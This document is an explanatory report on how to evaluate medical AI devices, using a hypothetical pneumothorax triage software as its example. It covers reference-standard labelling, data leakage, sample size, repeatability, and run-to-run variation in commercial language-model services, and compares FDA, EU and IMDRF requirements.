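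For triage software, a second reading of the same X-ray is easier to defend as the way to set the correct answer. The software only brings an image forward for a radiologist, so flagging a pneumothorax that no radiologist could see on it has little benefit. A company that uses this second reading should limit its claim to pneumothorax visible on the X-ray. For patients who also had a CT scan, it can report how many cases were not visible on the X-ray.

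### How readers label the images

Two radiologists from outside the company might read every test X-ray separately, using written criteria and example images for borderline appearances. A third, more experienced radiologist would decide the cases where they disagree. The company would keep all the original answers to measure how often the readers agreed.

The information readers receive affects their labels. A radiologist who knows that a doctor later inserted a chest drain will find some collapsed lungs that the image alone would not reveal. That may be an advantage, but a reviewer needs to know about it, and the FDA asks companies to state what data the readers received.

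Readers who label the test images should not see the software's output. A radiologist who sees a flag may search the image until something looks like a pneumothorax, and the label will then agree with the device. The FDA also wants the reference standard hidden from the people who use the device in the study. It recommends that readers label cases without knowing each other's decisions. If they settle every case by discussion from the start, a junior reader may defer to a senior one, and nobody can measure their disagreement afterwards.

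Overall agreement is a poor measure when a disease is rare. Imagine that two radiologists each label 20 of 1,000 X-rays as showing a pneumothorax, and that they agree on 14 of these. They disagree on only 12 images, so their overall agreement is 98.8%. But if each had picked 20 images at random, they would still have agreed on about 96% of the 1,000. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

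kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.988 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The company should report kappa with the raw counts, because the counts show that each radiologist gave six positive labels that the other rejected.

Some images will remain uncertain even after a third reading. Leaving them out makes the test easier, since an image that divides radiologists is probably hard for the software too. The FDA asks for a strategy for equivocal or missing answers but doesn't prescribe one. The company could report its results twice, counting the uncertain images first as diseased and then as healthy.

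### What the documents ask for

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds AI-specific items to an older checklist, STARD 2015. STARD 2015 already covers much of the reference standard, and the last column of the table shows its requirements. "Partly" means a document mentions something related.

| Point | 2025 US draft | N88 | N93 (draft) | CLAIM | STARD 2015 |
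|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for choosing the standard | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number and qualifications of readers | Yes | Partly, "appropriate expertise" | Partly, clinicians' input | Yes | Partly, enough detail to replicate |
| Information given to readers | Yes | No | No | Partly, instructions | Yes |
| Readers blinded to the device's output | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Settling disagreements | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly, indeterminate results |
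| Measuring variation between readers | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

IMDRF's N88 and N93 give developers little practical guidance on setting the correct answers. N88 bases the choice on "broad consensus, where available", and N93 refers to "suitable reference standards" without describing how to make one. CLAIM is much more practical. Tejani and colleagues ask for enough detail for another team to repeat the labelling, including the instructions to readers and any software that extracted labels from reports.

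None of the five sets a minimum number of readers or a minimum level of agreement. A company could have one radiologist label everything, describe this fully and satisfy most of CLAIM. The FDA comes closest to setting a limit on disagreement, since it asks whether the variation between clinicians is within commonly accepted standards for the task. None of the five requires a reference standard that is independent of the image under test.

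Some less widely known frameworks are more demanding. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a systematic review of 16 guidelines, RIDGE specifies that several experts should be involved in setting the correct answers. The CAR Framework recommends either a consensus of several experts or confirmation from clinical and pathological outcomes.

### What label errors do to the score

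Wrong labels can make even a perfect device look poor. Suppose 20 of 1,000 emergency X-rays show a pneumothorax and a device flags exactly those 20. If the readers wrongly label 1% of the other 980 as showing a pneumothorax, about ten more X-rays count as cases. The device flags none of them, so its measured sensitivity is 20 out of 30, or about 67%.

The damage is this large because the disease is rare. In a test set with 500 diseased and 500 healthy images, the same 1% error would add only five false cases, and the perfect device would score 500 out of 505, or 99%. A company that tests on a realistic mix of patients therefore needs more accurate labels than one that tests on an even split.

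Labeling errors can also make a device look more accurate than it is. If the readers miss five of the 20 cases and the software misses the same five, its measured sensitivity is 100%, although it finds only 75% of the cases. This is plausible when a company trains its model on labels from similar readers, because the model learns to miss the same kinds of cases. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that the direction of the error depends on whether the software and the readers tend to fail on the same images. Researchers can't determine this if their only labels come from readings of the same images the software analyzed.

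Having more readers label each image reduces labeling errors. If three radiologists each mislabel 1% of healthy images independently, a majority vote mislabels only about 0.03%, an average of less than one image in a set of 980. Real readers make many of the same mistakes on difficult images, so the improvement will be smaller.

Rechecking only the images on which the software and the labels disagree would save the company money, but it can only raise the device's score, never lower it, because nobody re-examines the errors that the software and the readers share. The FDA's 2007 guidance on reporting diagnostic test results advises against using this practice, known as discrepant resolution, to calculate sensitivity and specificity. A fairer method is to have the third radiologist recheck every positive label and a random sample of the negative ones, without seeing the software's output.

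### Leakage between development and test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during development. The model can then score well on cases that were already used to develop it, so the score doesn't show how it will perform on new patients.

*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks* (Yagis et al., 2021) measured how data leakage affects the accuracy of software that looks for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. A brain MRI scan consists of many flat slices. If researchers divide the slices at random, neighbouring slices from one patient end up in both the training and the test data, and the model can recognise the brain. Compared with dividing the data by patient, this raised the measured accuracy by 29% to 55%, depending on the data set.

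They then gave the patients in one data set random labels, so there was no disease pattern to learn. When they divided the data by patient, the model was right about 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they divided it by slice, accuracy was about 96%, which on its own would have made the model look excellent.

Chest X-rays carry the same risk. Someone who comes to the emergency department three times in a year has the same ribs, heart shape and perhaps pacemaker in every image. Tejani and colleagues say that medical image sets should generally be separated at the patient level or higher. For the pneumothorax company, this means assigning each patient to training, tuning or test data before dividing the images. Removing names can make it harder to check for patient overlap, because one person may have different code numbers at two hospitals. The company can also search for near-identical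 images.

Information about the test set can leak into development even when no patient is in both sets. A little leaks if the company adjusts the brightness of all its images using an average that includes the test set. More leaks if a developer looks at the test results and then changes the threshold.

Test data can also leak through general-purpose models, since their makers may have trained them on the public X-ray collections that a company later uses for testing. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites Balloccu and colleagues, who audited 255 ChatGPT studies and found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in a year. Those studies were not specifically medical, but a company that builds on such a model would do better to test it on hospital images that have never been public.

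Readers often can't tell whether leakage occurred. In *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, a 2021 review of software for diagnosing cancer, half of the studies documented two or fewer divisions of the data. Some of the results may therefore describe performance on tuning or even training data.

### How separate the test data must be

The FDA's draft has the strictest rule on separating test data of the documents compared here. It says that test data should in general come from different sites from the development data, and it asks for the controls that keep the test data from the developers. Using different sites also guards against a model that has learned one hospital's practices, while the controls guard against developers adjusting the model to suit the test.

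In N93, IMDRF's example of external validation is testing on a data set "separate from training data". On its own, this wording would allow a company to use other patients from the same hospital, or even its tuning data. Elsewhere, IMDRF says that the test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, which rules out tuning data but still allows other patients from the same hospital. N88 leaves the developer to decide how separate the data must be.

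CLAIM distinguishes internal testing, which uses a part of the original data that the developers held back, from external testing, which uses data from another source, such as a different institution. It doesn't require external testing, but researchers who did none should note and justify this as a limitation. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of software that detects disease around dental implants, found that studies met 73% of the applicable CLAIM items on average, although none had done external testing. A high CLAIM score is therefore weak evidence that a model works on data from other sources.

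EU law is less specific than the FDA's draft. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to verify and validate their software but doesn't mention training or test data. Article 10 of the AI Act includes labelling in its data governance requirements. The Act allows developers to take their tuning data from the training set. Test data should provide an independent evaluation, but the Act doesn't specify whether to separate it by patient or by hospital. A notified body can still ask for test data from separate hospitals, but it would have to base the request on the general duty to show that the device performs as intended.

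The pneumothorax company should follow the FDA's approach in both markets. It could give the test images to a hospital partner or a contractor, who would run the finished software once and return the results. Logging every access would give the reviewer a record to check.

If the software fails the test, the company may change it and want to test it again. By then the developers know the results, and each further attempt on the same data makes the test set more like tuning data. The FDA asks companies to justify repeated tests and explain any differences between the tested and released versions. After a substantial change, data from new patients would be the most convincing evidence.

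### How many cases the test needs

Like IMDRF's principles, the FDA's draft gives no number for the size of the test set. The FDA asks for a justification that ensures "adequate study power". Tejani and colleagues ask researchers to explain how they determined the size of the test set.

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends mainly on how many diseased patients the test includes. Of the 12,000 X-rays in the company's test, only the 240 that show a pneumothorax can be used to count missed cases. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty remains. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true sensitivity. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well in small samples.

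| Cases of pneumothorax | Detected | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13 | 93% | 69% to 99% |
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 240 | 216 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

The FDA says that a company can compare the lower end of the interval with a performance goal set in advance, and that relying on the measured figure alone is generally not acceptable in the main analysis. If the goal were a sensitivity above 80%, detecting 90 of 100 cases would pass and detecting 18 of 20 would fail, although both are 90%.

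A published formula gives the number of patients needed for a chosen precision. Buderer (1996), in *Incorporating the prevalence of disease into the sample size calculation for sensitivity and specificity*, uses:

patients needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (margin² × prevalence)

If the company expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it to within five percentage points, it needs 139 cases. At a prevalence of 2%, that means collecting about 7,000 X-rays. Testing against a performance goal requires a different calculation. If the software's true sensitivity is 90% and the goal is 80%, then by a standard formula it has an 80% chance of passing with about 107 cases.

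Some models give a probability, such as a 12% risk of sepsis, and users need to know whether that figure is right. For such models, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model with a binary outcome*, calculate the sample size needed to estimate each of several measures precisely, including the ratio of observed to predicted cases. The study then uses the largest of these sample sizes. The pneumothorax software only flags or doesn't flag, so Buderer's formula fits it better.

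Most test sets have too few cases in their subgroups. In the invented example, the company's data set contains only 14 people over 85 with a pneumothorax. If the software found 13 of them, the company could truthfully report a sensitivity of 93%, even though the true figure might be below 70%. Software with a true sensitivity of 75% would find at least 18 of 20 cases about one time in 11, but it would find at least 90 of 100 cases less than one time in 1,000.

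The FDA requires statistical power in a subgroup only if the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, the company should include "reasonable numbers" of patients. This is understandable, since a test with 107 cases in every combination of age, sex, ethnicity and X-ray unit would be impossibly large. But a company can then report a result from a subgroup too small to reveal a serious weakness. The company should print the interval and the number of cases beside every subgroup figure, and avoid writing that the software "performs equally well" in a group with 14 cases.

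Including several images from the same patient can make a sample look larger than it is. If 100 positive X-rays come from 50 patients with two each, each patient's second image adds less information than an image from a new patient would. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results for each pair, the 100 images give about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the confidence interval for a sensitivity of 90% widens from 83–94% to about 81–95%. The FDA asks companies to account for repeated images in their calculations.

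### Looking for these faults with PROBAST+AI

CLAIM and STARD-AI help authors describe a study. PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in 2025, helps a reviewer judge whether the methods could have distorted the results. It applies to models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome.

The tool has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it (*Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*). Each part covers four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The reviewer answers each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", with an option for missing information, and then rates each area. If one area has a high risk of bias, the whole part is rated high risk (*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*), so good data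 can't compensate for leakage.

For the pneumothorax software, a reviewer would consider the reference standard under "outcome", and leakage and sample size mainly under "analysis". In *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, two reviewers used PROBAST+AI to look for patients who appeared in both the development and evaluation data. They also looked for predictors that would not yet be available when a doctor needed the prediction.

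PROBAST+AI leaves the reviewer to judge whether a test set is large enough. The 2019 explanatory paper for the original PROBAST suggests that a validation study include at least 100 participants with the outcome. The company's 240 cases would meet this minimum, but its 14 cases in people over 85 would not if a reviewer applied it to subgroups.

The tool also depends on what the researchers disclose. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the original PROBAST instead of the newer tool, partly because many of the studies it reviewed reported too little about safeguards against leakage. With the newer tool, most of the poor ratings would have reflected missing information rather than proven bias. A regulator can check more than someone who has only the journal article, because it can ask the company for the list of patients in each data set, the readers' original labels and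 the log of who opened the test data.

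## Testing whether the device gives the same result again

An accuracy test usually runs the software once on each image. The pneumothorax software might find 216 of 240 collapsed lungs in such a test, but that result doesn't show whether the software would flag the same patients if a radiographer X-rayed them again five minutes later. If the flags changed often, a patient's place in the queue would depend partly on chance.

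### Repeatability and reproducibility

In its 2025 draft, the FDA defines repeatability as how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions, and reproducibility as how closely they agree under different conditions that the company specified in advance, such as another operator or device. The FDA calls a study of either one a precision study.

With X-ray software, the company can repeat the analysis alone or the whole X-ray:

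| What the company repeats | What can change the result | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis of one image file, on the same computer | Rounding inside the software | Repeatability of the software |
| The X-ray, with the same radiographer and X-ray unit | Also the patient's position and breathing, and image noise | Repeatability of the whole measurement |
| The X-ray, with another radiographer or unit | Also technique and equipment | Reproducibility |

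The company can repeat the analysis without new patients by running its 12,000 test images through the finished software twice and comparing the scores. The pneumothorax model doesn't change after release and makes no random choices, so the scores should match. Tiny differences are still possible because computers round numbers, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order in which a graphics processor adds them. They change the flag only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold. If no flag changes in the 12,000 images, the company can be 95% confident that the flag would change for fewer than 0.025% of images. It should repeat the test on every type of computer that hospitals will use.

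### Repeating the X-ray

Suppose 200 emergency patients have two X-rays within minutes, taken by the same radiographer on the same unit, and the flag differs in 6 of them. The disagreement is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. The full results might look like this:

| | Flagged the second time | Not flagged the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the first time | 10 | 3 |
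| Not flagged the first time | 3 | 184 |

As with the radiologists' labels, overall agreement overstates consistency when positive results are rare. Of the 13 patients flagged the first time, 3 (23%) were not flagged the second time, and kappa is about 0.75. The interval around the 23% runs from 8% to 50%, so even a study of 200 patients provides little information about how stable a flag is. It provides even less about patients with a collapsed lung, because at a prevalence of 2% it would include only about four of them.

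The flag also doesn't show how close each patient's score came to the threshold. The FDA therefore recommends analysing the model's underlying score and reporting its standard deviation for repeated measurements of the same patient. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.04. If each patient's repeated scores follow a bell curve, a patient whose average score is 0.54 would get no flag on about 16% of X-rays, compared with about 1 in 740 for a patient whose average is 0.62.

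The FDA's other suggested measure, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It suits triage software less well. A healthy patient whose scores average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a coefficient of 50%, which looks alarming even though the scores never come near the threshold.

To test reproducibility, the company could take the second X-ray on a different unit. If switching units adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.03, and this is independent of the variation between repeated X-rays, the two combine as follows:

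standard deviation across units = √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05

The patient with an average score of 0.54 would then get no flag about 21% of the time. Separating the sources of variation this way, called variance component analysis, helps the company decide what to fix. It may be able to correct for differences in brightness between units, but it can't make patients hold their breath the same way each time.

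The direction of the changes matters too. If three patients lose a flag on the second unit and three gain one, the changes may be random. If all six gain one, the second unit probably produces higher scores, because six random changes would all go the same way in only about one study in 32.

A company can do this testing early and cheaply because it doesn't need to establish which patients have a pneumothorax. The FDA points out that reducing variation at this stage can make the later accuracy study more likely to succeed.

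Obtaining the second X-ray is the hard part. The FDA accepts that not every diagnostic device needs a precision study, and cites radiation as an example of why repeated tests may be too harmful. The dose from a chest X-ray is small, but an ethics committee would still ask why 200 patients should receive a second one they don't need. The company could instead collect pairs that radiographers took for clinical reasons. But those pairs are not typical, because radiographers usually take an immediate repeat because the first image was poor.

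Altering existing images avoids the problem. The FDA notes that image classifiers can be sensitive to small shifts, rotations, changes in brightness and random noise. After the main accuracy test, the company could rotate each of its 240 images of pneumothorax by two degrees and run the software again. If 12 of the 216 correct flags disappeared and no new ones appeared, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 85%. This would test many more diseased patients than the 200 pairs, but it can't reproduce changes in a patient's breathing or posture.

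### What US and EU device rules require

US rules require a precision study, or something close to it, for some device types. The special controls for retinal diagnostic software (21 CFR 886.1100), which looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina, require clinical data on how the results vary with the user and the camera. The special controls for software that helps pathologists examine digital slides (21 CFR 864.3750) require a precision study covering operators, scanners and sites.

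The rule for radiology triage software has no such requirement. A company can meet the rule's requirement for subgroup results by testing different patients on different units. This shows whether accuracy is similar across units, but not whether the same patient would get the same flag on each one.

The FDA says in its draft that repeatability and reproducibility studies "can still help" it understand the uncertainty of a device's output, even where no law or guidance for the device type requires them. It adds that a device may need a precision study if it estimates a defined measurement for which an accepted reference method exists. That would probably include software that gives the width of a pneumothorax in millimetres, but not software that only flags the image. The FDA also recommends testing how well a model performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions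 of use, as appropriate to the risk. This recommendation is the strongest reason in the draft for the pneumothorax company to test the software on altered images or different units.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is more direct, requiring manufacturers to design software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use (Annex I, Section 17.1). This requirement already applies to the pneumothorax company. The regulation doesn't define repeatability or prescribe a test, so the company and its notified body have to agree on what would demonstrate it.

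Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Accuracy can stay the same while the results for individual patients change. If the pneumothorax software were run on the same 240 cases in January and June, it could find 216 both times but miss a different set of 24. Its sensitivity would be stable, but up to 48 patients would have received different results. A reviewer would have to ask for each patient's results to detect this, since the two totals would be identical.

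### Why language models give different answers

Before a November 2024 advisory meeting on generative AI, the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) described older, non-generative models as "generally considered reproducible". That is true if the input is the same file, but a fixed model can still give two results for one patient, as the 200 pairs of X-rays illustrate. Generative models may also give different outputs for exactly the same input.

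A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which in theory makes the answer repeatable.

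In practice, a device that relies on a commercial language model service often doesn't give the same result again. The service processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and every later word may then differ. The customer can't see the batch or choose the hardware.

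### An experiment with 14 commercial deployments

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how often this happens by testing seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Suzuki ran each model through two routes, such as the developer's own service and another company's cloud, for a total of 14 deployments. The models checked regulatory documents rather than diagnosing patients. Each of the 70 prompts contained one requirement and public FDA documents about a blood glucose meter. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", with a reason and supporting quotations.

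Suzuki sent each prompt as an identical request five times on each of two days, with the temperature set to zero wherever the service accepted that. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed their answer to at least one prompt, ten within the first day and two only between the two days.

The rates varied widely. The table gives the first-day results for some of the deployments, as the number of prompts out of 70 on which at least one of the five runs differed:

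| Model and route | Answer changed | Cited passage changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

One requirement was that a study use at least two meters and take at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. Of five runs of Claude Opus 5.5, one found the requirement met, one found it not met, and three could not determine whether it was. The two runs that disagreed cited different studies in the same document.

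Some obvious remedies did not work. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and the four Google deployments accept the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. Suzuki also reduced the amount of reasoning the model did before answering in the eight deployments that allowed this. The number of prompts with a changed answer rose in seven of them, including from 14 to 42 for GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's service.

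Controlling the computer did make the results repeatable. Suzuki ran an openly available model, Gemma 4 31B, on a single graphics processor with software that keeps each result independent of other requests processed at the same time. All 700 outputs over the two days were identical. With that protection off and eight senders submitting requests at once, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the answer on 5. The protection made the run 18% slower. Even with it, a different model of graphics processor could change the output, so a company that relies on this method has to record its hardware as well as its software.

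Suzuki works for GFLOPS, a company in Tokyo, and Suzuki's own system performed best. That is a reason to repeat the comparison independently, although the commercial results don't depend on it. Other researchers have also found variation. Suzuki cites a preprint by Rover and colleagues that covered five providers. For the two models tested on every task, repeated outputs at a temperature of zero matched exactly only 22% of the time on average.

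The pneumothorax company can't use the experiment to estimate how often a chatbot would change its medical advice, because questions about drains and X-rays may be easier or harder than questions about regulatory documents. The experiment applies more directly to companies that use language models to check their own technical files. ISO 13485 requires these companies to validate the software they use in their quality system.

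### What the FDA has asked about generative devices

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee recommended that premarket evaluation of generative devices cover repeatability and reproducibility, along with hallucination rates, error rates and the severity of errors (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2024). It also said users may need to know that an output might not be reproducible.

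The committee expected companies to find this difficult if their device relies on another firm's foundation model, and suggested that they provide as much information as possible about that model's training data. That information doesn't help much with repeatability, because it doesn't show how often an answer changes. But the difficulty is also smaller for repeatability, because anyone with access to the finished device can measure this by asking the same question many times, as Suzuki did without seeing inside any of the commercial models. The more serious problem is that the result may no longer hold after the supplier changes its service.

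The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper contains a more detailed proposal but sets no requirements. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA is considering for testing generative devices. Element R.1 covers robustness, reliability and reproducibility, and involves repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in input order, and long conversations.

To cover R.1 for the chat window that it might add, the pneumothorax company could take the question "The software flagged this X-ray but I can't see a pneumothorax. What should I do?" and test it in four ways:

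- It sends the identical question 20 times in new conversations.
- It rewrites the question as a hurried doctor might: "flagged but looks normal to me, next step?"
- It gives the patient's age and symptoms before the question in some runs and after it in others.
- It asks the question at the start of a conversation and again after 30 other questions.

Only the first test measures repeatability. The others measure reproducibility under conditions the company has chosen in advance. They matter more for a chat window, because two doctors will hardly ever type exactly the same words. A model could pass the first test perfectly and still give the hurried doctor different advice.

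The law firm WSGR says the FDA would look at the final device as users receive it, not just the foundation model, because prompts, safeguards and the user interface all affect performance. Suzuki's results support this approach. The same version of Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same settings, changed its text on 31 prompts through one route and on 2 through the other. A consistency score published by the model's developer would therefore be poor evidence of the consistency of a device that reaches the model by a different route.

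R.1 still leaves the company to decide how much to test and how much change to accept. Innolitics reports that the FDA wants methods and acceptance criteria set in advance, but its account of R.1 gives no number of runs or paraphrases and no acceptable rate of change. DHInsights reports that the FDA doubts whether methods designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit generative devices at all, which may be part of the reason.

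### How many repeats are enough

Five identical answers in a row look reassuring, but they prove little. Suppose a chatbot departs from its usual answer 45% of the time. The chance that five runs all give the usual answer is 0.55 multiplied by itself five times, or about 5%. Five runs without a change therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 45%. The general formula is:

highest plausible rate of change = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of runs)

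| Runs without a change | Highest plausible rate of change |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These figures apply to a single question. Testing many questions reveals more about the device as a whole, and Suzuki uses the same formula for this. If none of 70 prompts gets a different answer in five runs, the share of similar prompts that would is probably below 4.2%. But with only five runs each, any one of the 70 could still be quite unstable.

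A company with a fixed budget will find more problems by asking many questions a few times each than by asking a few questions many times. Suppose it can afford 1,000 answers, and one question in 20 is unstable, with the chatbot giving a different answer in 20% of runs. If the company asks 200 questions five times each, about ten will be unstable, and it can expect to catch six or seven of them. If it asks 10 questions 100 times each, there is a 60% chance that none of them is unstable. The company can then do extra runs of the questions where a changed answer would do the most harm, such as whether to insert a drain.

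It should also spread the runs over several days. In Suzuki's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same answer in all five runs of each day, through both routes, but some answers changed between the first day and the second. A one-day test would have missed these changes. Laboratories have long planned for day-to-day variation. A common design for testing the precision of a blood test, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute's guideline EP05, uses two runs a day for 20 days, with two measurements in each run.

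### Should identical output be a requirement?

Annex 22, a draft addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines, would allow AI models in critical applications only if they don't change during use and always give identical outputs for identical inputs. Critical applications are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft would exclude generative AI and language models from these applications, but drug factories could use them elsewhere if qualified staff took responsibility for the output.

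The European Commission took comments on the draft of Annex 22 from July to October 2025. Drug makers should check whether a final version has replaced it. The annex doesn't apply to medical devices, so the pneumothorax company can ignore it. But it shows what a simple, testable rule would look like, because an inspector can find a violation just by running the same input twice.

The best argument for such a rule concerns software changes. Suzuki points out that if a system's output varies from run to run, a single difference after an update could come from the update or from ordinary variation, and only repeated runs can tell them apart. With a deterministic system, any difference must come from something that changed, which makes an audit much easier.

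Even so, identical output gives patients little assurance that the result is correct. Software that never flagged any X-ray would be perfectly repeatable but would miss every collapsed lung. Suzuki also distinguishes reproducibility from accuracy, and says exact reproducibility is neither a regulatory requirement nor sufficient for validation.

Forcing a language model to be consistent can also make some of its errors permanent. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice on one question in 60% of runs. On another question, it is right in 40% of runs and makes the same mistake in the other 60%. If its maker changes it to always give its most common answer, it will always get the first question right and the second wrong. A test that measures only variation will not detect the error. Before the change, a doctor who asked the second question twice might have noticed the contradiction.

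A rule like the one in Annex 22 makes sense for a factory that inspects millions of nearly identical tablets. It would be much less useful for a chat window, where the wording of the input varies constantly. The company can easily meet such a rule for the pneumothorax flag by rerunning its image files, and it should, but this wouldn't replace a test with new X-rays or altered images.

The table compares what the documents ask for:

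| Document | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US rule for retinal diagnostic software | Clinical data on variation between users and cameras | Binding |
| US rule for digital pathology software | Precision study across operators, scanners and sites | Binding |
| US rule for radiology triage software | No repeat testing | Binding |
| FDA's 2025 draft | Precision study for some measuring devices; helpful for others | Recommendation, once final |
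| EU Medical Device Regulation | Design that ensures repeatability | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Consistent accuracy and robustness | Binding for devices from August 2028 |
| FDA advisory committee, 2024 | Repeatability and reproducibility of generative devices | Advice to the FDA |
| FDA discussion paper, element R.1 | Repeated runs, paraphrases, input order, long conversations | None |
| EU draft Annex 22 | Identical output for identical input in critical uses | Draft when published in 2025; drug manufacturing only |

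Annex 22 in effect allows no variation in results for identical inputs. None of the other frameworks sets a maximum rate of variation. A requirement for a single type of device can be more detailed. In Suzuki's example, the requirement for blood glucose meters specifies both the number of meters and the number of measurements.

### Judging variation by its effect on patients

Without an official limit, a company has to decide which differences matter. At the 2024 advisory meeting, Bernardo Bizzo, who presented the American College of Radiology's programme for monitoring AI, argued for examining the content of varying outputs and how they affect patient safety and clinicians' decisions. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), he recommended tracking the changes radiologists make to AI-drafted reports before finalising them, especially clinically meaningful ones. Garcia,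 Sidulova and Badano (2025) write in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* that assessment requires both a thorough understanding of the clinical task and awareness of variability in performance.

For the chat window, the company could sort differences between answers to the same question into three grades:

| First answer | Second answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
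| A flag is not a diagnosis, so read the whole image. | Read the whole image, because a flag is not a diagnosis. | None |
| Read the whole image. | Read the whole image. Most flags in emergency departments are false. | More information, same action |
| Read the whole image. | Insert a chest drain. | Different treatment |

A word-by-word comparison would count all three pairs as failures and be of little use for finding the dangerous one. In Suzuki's experiment, 8 of the 14 deployments changed some of the text on all 70 prompts, so a company using one of them would still have to read every pair. The company would do better to have the software record the recommended action in a separate field, which a computer can compare.

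That field doesn't capture every change that could affect a doctor's decision. In 12 of the 14 deployments in Suzuki's results, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the answers did, and a doctor who checks the evidence might reach a different decision depending on which passage appears. Wording can matter too. "Possible pneumothorax" and "probable pneumothorax" might both count as advice to look again, but a tired doctor may look harder after reading the second. Clinicians should therefore grade a sample of the answers without knowing which version or run each came from, and the company should report how often the graders agree.

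The same approach works for the X-ray flag. If all six patients whose flags changed had healthy lungs, the changes slightly altered the reading order. If two of them had a pneumothorax, each was flagged on one X-ray but not the other, and the missing flag could have meant a long wait. The company should report these cases separately, even though the disagreement is 3% either way.

Once the company has defined a harmful change, it can set a limit on how often that change may happen before testing starts. For the chat window, the limit might be that fewer than 1% of questions produce answers that lead to different treatment when each question is run five times. If the company draws 299 questions at random from those that doctors are likely to ask, and none produces such a change, it can claim with 95% confidence that the device meets the limit. Allowing one failure requires 473 questions. The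 company has to choose between the two designs in advance, because adding questions after a failure until the result passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

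## Reporting a study so that others can reproduce it

A study is reproducible if another team, given the study's data, code and description, obtains the same figures. Whether a device's results hold on another day or another X-ray unit is a separate question. Suppose the pneumothorax company reports in a paper that its software found 216 of 240 collapsed lungs. An outside team using the company's materials should also get 216.

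Reproducing a result doesn't prove it is right. Anyone who repeated the brain scan experiment with randomly divided slices would again get about 96% accuracy on meaningless labels. But a team with the code could see how the researchers had divided the slices and find the mistake.

### What another team needs

Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, use three levels of reproducibility from earlier work. Technical reproducibility means that the same code and data give exactly the published figures. Statistical reproducibility means that results are equivalent with resampled data or different random choices in training. Conceptual reproducibility means that the claim holds in a similar but new setting, such as another hospital. Wu and colleagues concentrate on the technical level because outsiders would struggle to investigate the other two without code and data.

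To recompute the figure of 216, the outside team would need:

- the test images and their reference labels
- the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the code that runs the model
- the settings, such as the threshold and the steps that prepare each image
- the exact version of every piece of software involved
- the code that turns the model's scores into the published figures
- the analysis plan, with its date

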